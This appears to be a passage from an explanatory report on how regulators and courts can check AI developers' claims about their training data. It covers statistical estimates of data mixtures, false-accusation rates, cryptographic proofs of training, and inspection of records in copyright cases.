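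A developer's claim that it did not use a dataset is harder to confirm than to contradict. A test result indicating that the dataset was used is strong evidence if the held-out set is sound, but researchers dispute whether it is in most real cases. A negative result may only mean that the method missed a small amount of use. The claim also needs to define "use", because a developer who never downloaded a newspaper's archive may still have trained on copies of its articles from Common Crawl. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website for training, but this is voluntary.

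The claim that a model's training data contains "no outputs of other models" is, taken literally, almost certainly false for any model trained on a recent web crawl, because people post chatbot answers online. A developer could more plausibly claim that it did not generate training text with another company's model. Outsiders have little chance of checking this, because the best test for distillation works poorly with unfamiliar teacher models and requires the teacher's reasoning traces.

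### How to test a stated mixture

Suppose a developer says that a base model's training data was about 15% code. The auditor should work in this order:

1. State the claim precisely. For example, source files made up 15% of pretraining tokens, counting repeats and excluding code on web pages. The auditor also sets a tolerance, such as 12% to 18%.
2. Fix the method, including the prompts, the categories and the classifier.
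3. Run the method on models with published recipes, leaving out any that helped to choose its settings, and record the errors for code.
4. Use those errors to decide which estimates would contradict the claim.
5. Run the method on the target model and compare.

The order matters because an auditor who sees the target's results first can pick the settings that produce a violation, even without meaning to. Luo and colleagues tried six styles of prompt and got very different estimates from the same models. If each style had an independent 5% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim, an auditor who tried all six would have a 26% chance of finding at least one contradiction.

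LLMSurgeon's errors on code show how the fourth step works. On seven models, its estimates ranged from 4.6 points too low, for GPT-Neo, to 18.3 points too high, for Amber. If the auditor uses these extremes as limits, an estimate contradicts the claim only if it is below 12 − 4.6 = 7.4% or above 18 + 18.3 = 36.3%. A developer who claimed 15% and used 30% would probably pass.

Even these wide limits do not make false accusations rare. Suppose the target's error comes from the same distribution as the other seven. Each of the eight errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the target's error has a one in eight chance of being above the other seven, and the same chance of being below them. An honest developer could therefore fail the test up to a quarter of the time.

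More reference models would reduce this risk. With n models, the chance that the audited model's error exceeds the largest of theirs is 1/(n + 1). An auditor therefore needs 19 models to reduce the chance to 5% and 99 to reduce it to 1%, unless they assume something about the distribution of the errors. Few developers have published full recipes for large models, and many of those models are related. GPT-Neo and the two Pythia models in this example all trained on the Pile, so they provide less information than three unrelated models would.

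The calculation also assumes that the target resembles the reference models. A closed assistant with extensive post-training does not resemble a base model from 2023, and adding a few more such base models to the reference set would not fix the mismatch.

### Testing a 5% ceiling on books

Suppose a developer says that books made up no more than 5% of the training data, and an auditor estimates 12% using a method with an error of up to 9 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 3% to 21%, so the developer's claim may be true.

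The estimate contradicts the claim only if it is above 5 + 9 = 14%. An estimate that high is guaranteed only if the true share exceeds 14 + 9 = 23%. The developer could therefore use more than four times the stated maximum and still pass the check.

The method can't confirm the claim either, because even an estimate of zero would allow a true share of 9%. An estimate can confirm a ceiling only if its error is smaller than the ceiling. To be sure of catching a developer whose training data was 10% books, the auditor would need an error of no more than 2.5 points.

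The 9-point figure comes from LLMSurgeon's result on Olmo 3, where Luo and colleagues list books at 12.6% and the method estimated 3.4%. If a developer with that recipe had claimed to use under 5% books, the estimate would have supported the false claim. However, those "books" seem to be academic PDFs, so the error on actual books might be smaller or larger.

Hayase and colleagues' tokenizer method had a typical error of only 1.3 percentage points in controlled tests with five English sources, one of which was books. That would be accurate enough, but the method estimates the makeup of the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. For the first Llama model, it estimated 23.1% books, while the model's own training data contained 4.5%. An auditor who applied the estimate to the model's data would have wrongly accused Meta of exceeding a 5% ceiling.

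### False accusations

A test that is usually right can still produce mostly wrong accusations when few of the claims it checks are false. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. The test catches 80% of the false claims, which is 16, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 true claims, which is 49. About three-quarters of the 65 flagged claims are therefore true.

The result depends heavily on how often the test flags a true claim:

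| True claims wrongly flagged | False claims caught | Honest developers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 16 | 123 | 88% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 6% |

The top row is the rate for a one-sided test that uses the largest error on seven reference models as its limit. The rates for the stricter tests assume that they still catch 80% of the false claims. This favours the stricter tests, because in practice a stricter limit would miss more false claims.

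A second test can remove many of the wrong flags. If it has the same accuracy as the 5% test and makes independent mistakes, it will also flag about 13 of the 16 false claims but only two or three of the 49 true ones. But two tests often make the same mistake. If a developer's web text contains an unusual number of programming tutorials, a classifier might label them as code, and a test based on losses might also indicate too much code.

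Nobody knows what fraction of developers' claims about their data are false, so a regulator can't calculate how many accusations would be wrong. But the same test result is stronger evidence against a developer whom a whistleblower has already accused than against one picked at random, because a violation was already much more likely.

### Looking for toxic text

Luo and colleagues suggest a more modest use for these estimates, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Their example is the toxic-text experiment described earlier, in which LLMSurgeon estimated true shares of 5%, 10% and 20% at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. They propose using such estimates to choose which saved copies of a model to send for expensive safety testing, but say the estimates should not replace tests of what the model writes.

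For this purpose the method only has to rank the models correctly, and it did. The bias of two to three points mostly cancels when the auditor compares models. The estimated share rose by 4.1 points between the first two models, where the true rise was 5, and by 10.7 points between the last two, where the true rise was 10.

A real search for toxic text would be harder than this experiment. A developer's data might contain abusive forum posts, extremist pamphlets or violent fiction, and a classifier trained on one kind could miss the others.

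Repetition probably also made the experiment easier. Each GPT-2 model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so a 5% share is 600 million. RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied the toxic text, contains only about 100,000 sentences, or a few million tokens. Unless the researchers added other text, the 5% model must have trained on each sentence well over a hundred times, and the 20% model four times as often. A model can memorise sentences repeated that often, and a classifier would easily recognise them. The same share of varied toxic text, without repetition, might be harder to detect.

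### Checks that need the developer's help

A developer who cooperates can provide far better evidence, most simply a random sample of the training data. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 passages, with every training token equally likely to be picked, and finds that 5% come from books. The 95% margin of error is about one percentage point. People can label the passages by hand, and the model's behaviour doesn't affect the result.

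The auditor still has to know that the sample came from the data the developer really used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, called a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier checks that they are consistent with each other.

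One check is to rerun the training between two saved copies of the model and see whether the first turns into the second. But Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can look for substitute batches that would have had nearly the same effect. Choi and colleagues make this harder by having the developer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, which leaves the developer much less freedom to choose batches afterwards.

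Another check relies on a model temporarily overfitting to text it has just been trained on. If the developer used a batch at the stated point in training, the model's loss on that batch should be unusually low in the next saved copy. This check takes much less computation than rerunning the training. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks from earlier work on proving that a developer carried out a training run.

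Small deceptions are the hardest to catch by rerunning. If a developer falsified 10% of the stretches of training between saved copies, an auditor rerunning 20 at random would have an 88% chance of including a false one. If the developer falsified only 1%, the chance would be 18%, and the auditor would have to rerun about 300 to raise it to 95%. For a large model, this could cost a substantial part of the original training budget.

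Later work deals with two practical obstacles. The first is that different graphics processors give slightly different results, so a dishonest developer can blame the hardware when the rerun does not match. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer train at higher precision than necessary and record how certain numbers were rounded. An auditor with a different type of processor can then reproduce the training exactly. They demonstrated this on three types of processor, with an image classifier and the smallest GPT-2.

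The other obstacle is secrecy, since these checks require the developer to show someone the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues use one to prove that a developer trained a model correctly on a particular dataset, while keeping the model and the dataset secret. For an image model with 10 million parameters, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step, and checking it took a fraction of a second. Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters and train for many steps, so the method would have to become vastly faster. The developer would also need to prove something about what the secret dataset contains, such as its share of books.

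All these methods require the developer to keep suitable records during training. The AI Office can demand information from developers, but a developer who did not save intermediate copies of the model or commit to a random seed can't provide this kind of proof afterwards.

### Inspection in copyright cases

Courts can order a developer to open its records. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the company let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. They also said OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident, so the experts had to repeat some of the work.

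Records can also reveal facts that no test of a model could, such as whether its developer bought a book or copied it illegally, since the model behaves the same way in either case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The company settled the case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Anthropic trained on only some of the books it had collected, so the number of downloads does not measure its training data.

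Łapacz and colleagues argue that copyright disputes require estimates of how much data a developer used, not just whether the developer used it. They cite US copyright law, under which a court deciding whether a use is fair considers how much of the copyrighted work someone used. But this test concerns the portion of each work. A developer could use 50% of an archive by copying half its articles in full or by copying half of every article, and a court might treat the two cases very differently.

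Inspection can also affect the privacy of people outside the case, because training data can contain private messages, medical details and other personal information that an outside expert may see during a search. In the newspapers' case, the court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which were evidence of what the model writes rather than of its training data. The conversations had identifying details removed, but OpenAI had objected that handing them over would invade its users' privacy.

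### Arguments for and against using estimates

The best argument for estimating mixtures from outside is that it takes little computing power and does not need the developer's permission. Luo and colleagues ran LLMSurgeon on one type of consumer graphics card for every model in their benchmark except the largest. A regulator with a small staff and 80 summaries to check has to decide which developers to question first. A wrong flag at this stage leads to a letter asking for more information, which the developer can answer with records, so an error rate too high to justify a fine may be acceptable.

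The measured errors do not support the stronger claim by Luo and colleagues that their method is a way to enforce transparency without relying on voluntary disclosure. Enforcing a rule requires showing that a developer broke it, and the method can show this only for very large discrepancies in base models.

Critics can also object that the screening would stop working once developers knew about it. A developer could run a published method on its own model before release, then adjust the post-training until the estimate matched its public claim. An honest developer might do the same to avoid a false accusation. A regulator could keep its prompts and classifier secret, but developers and independent researchers could not then check the method's error rates.

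Screening could also discourage disclosure. With current methods, some true figures would appear false, so a developer that publishes exact shares risks being wrongly contradicted, while one that writes "strong English coverage" does not. A regulator could avoid this by questioning the vaguest summaries first and treating a mismatch with exact figures as a reason to request a data sample.

The effect on trade secrets is also disputed. xAI argues that even a high-level summary would destroy the value of its datasets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs this information because large companies control what anyone can learn about their systems. The EU's form is a compromise that leaves out the exact mixture, partly to protect trade secrets. Outside estimates weaken that protection as they become more accurate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that competitors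 could use their method to work out a developer's recipe.
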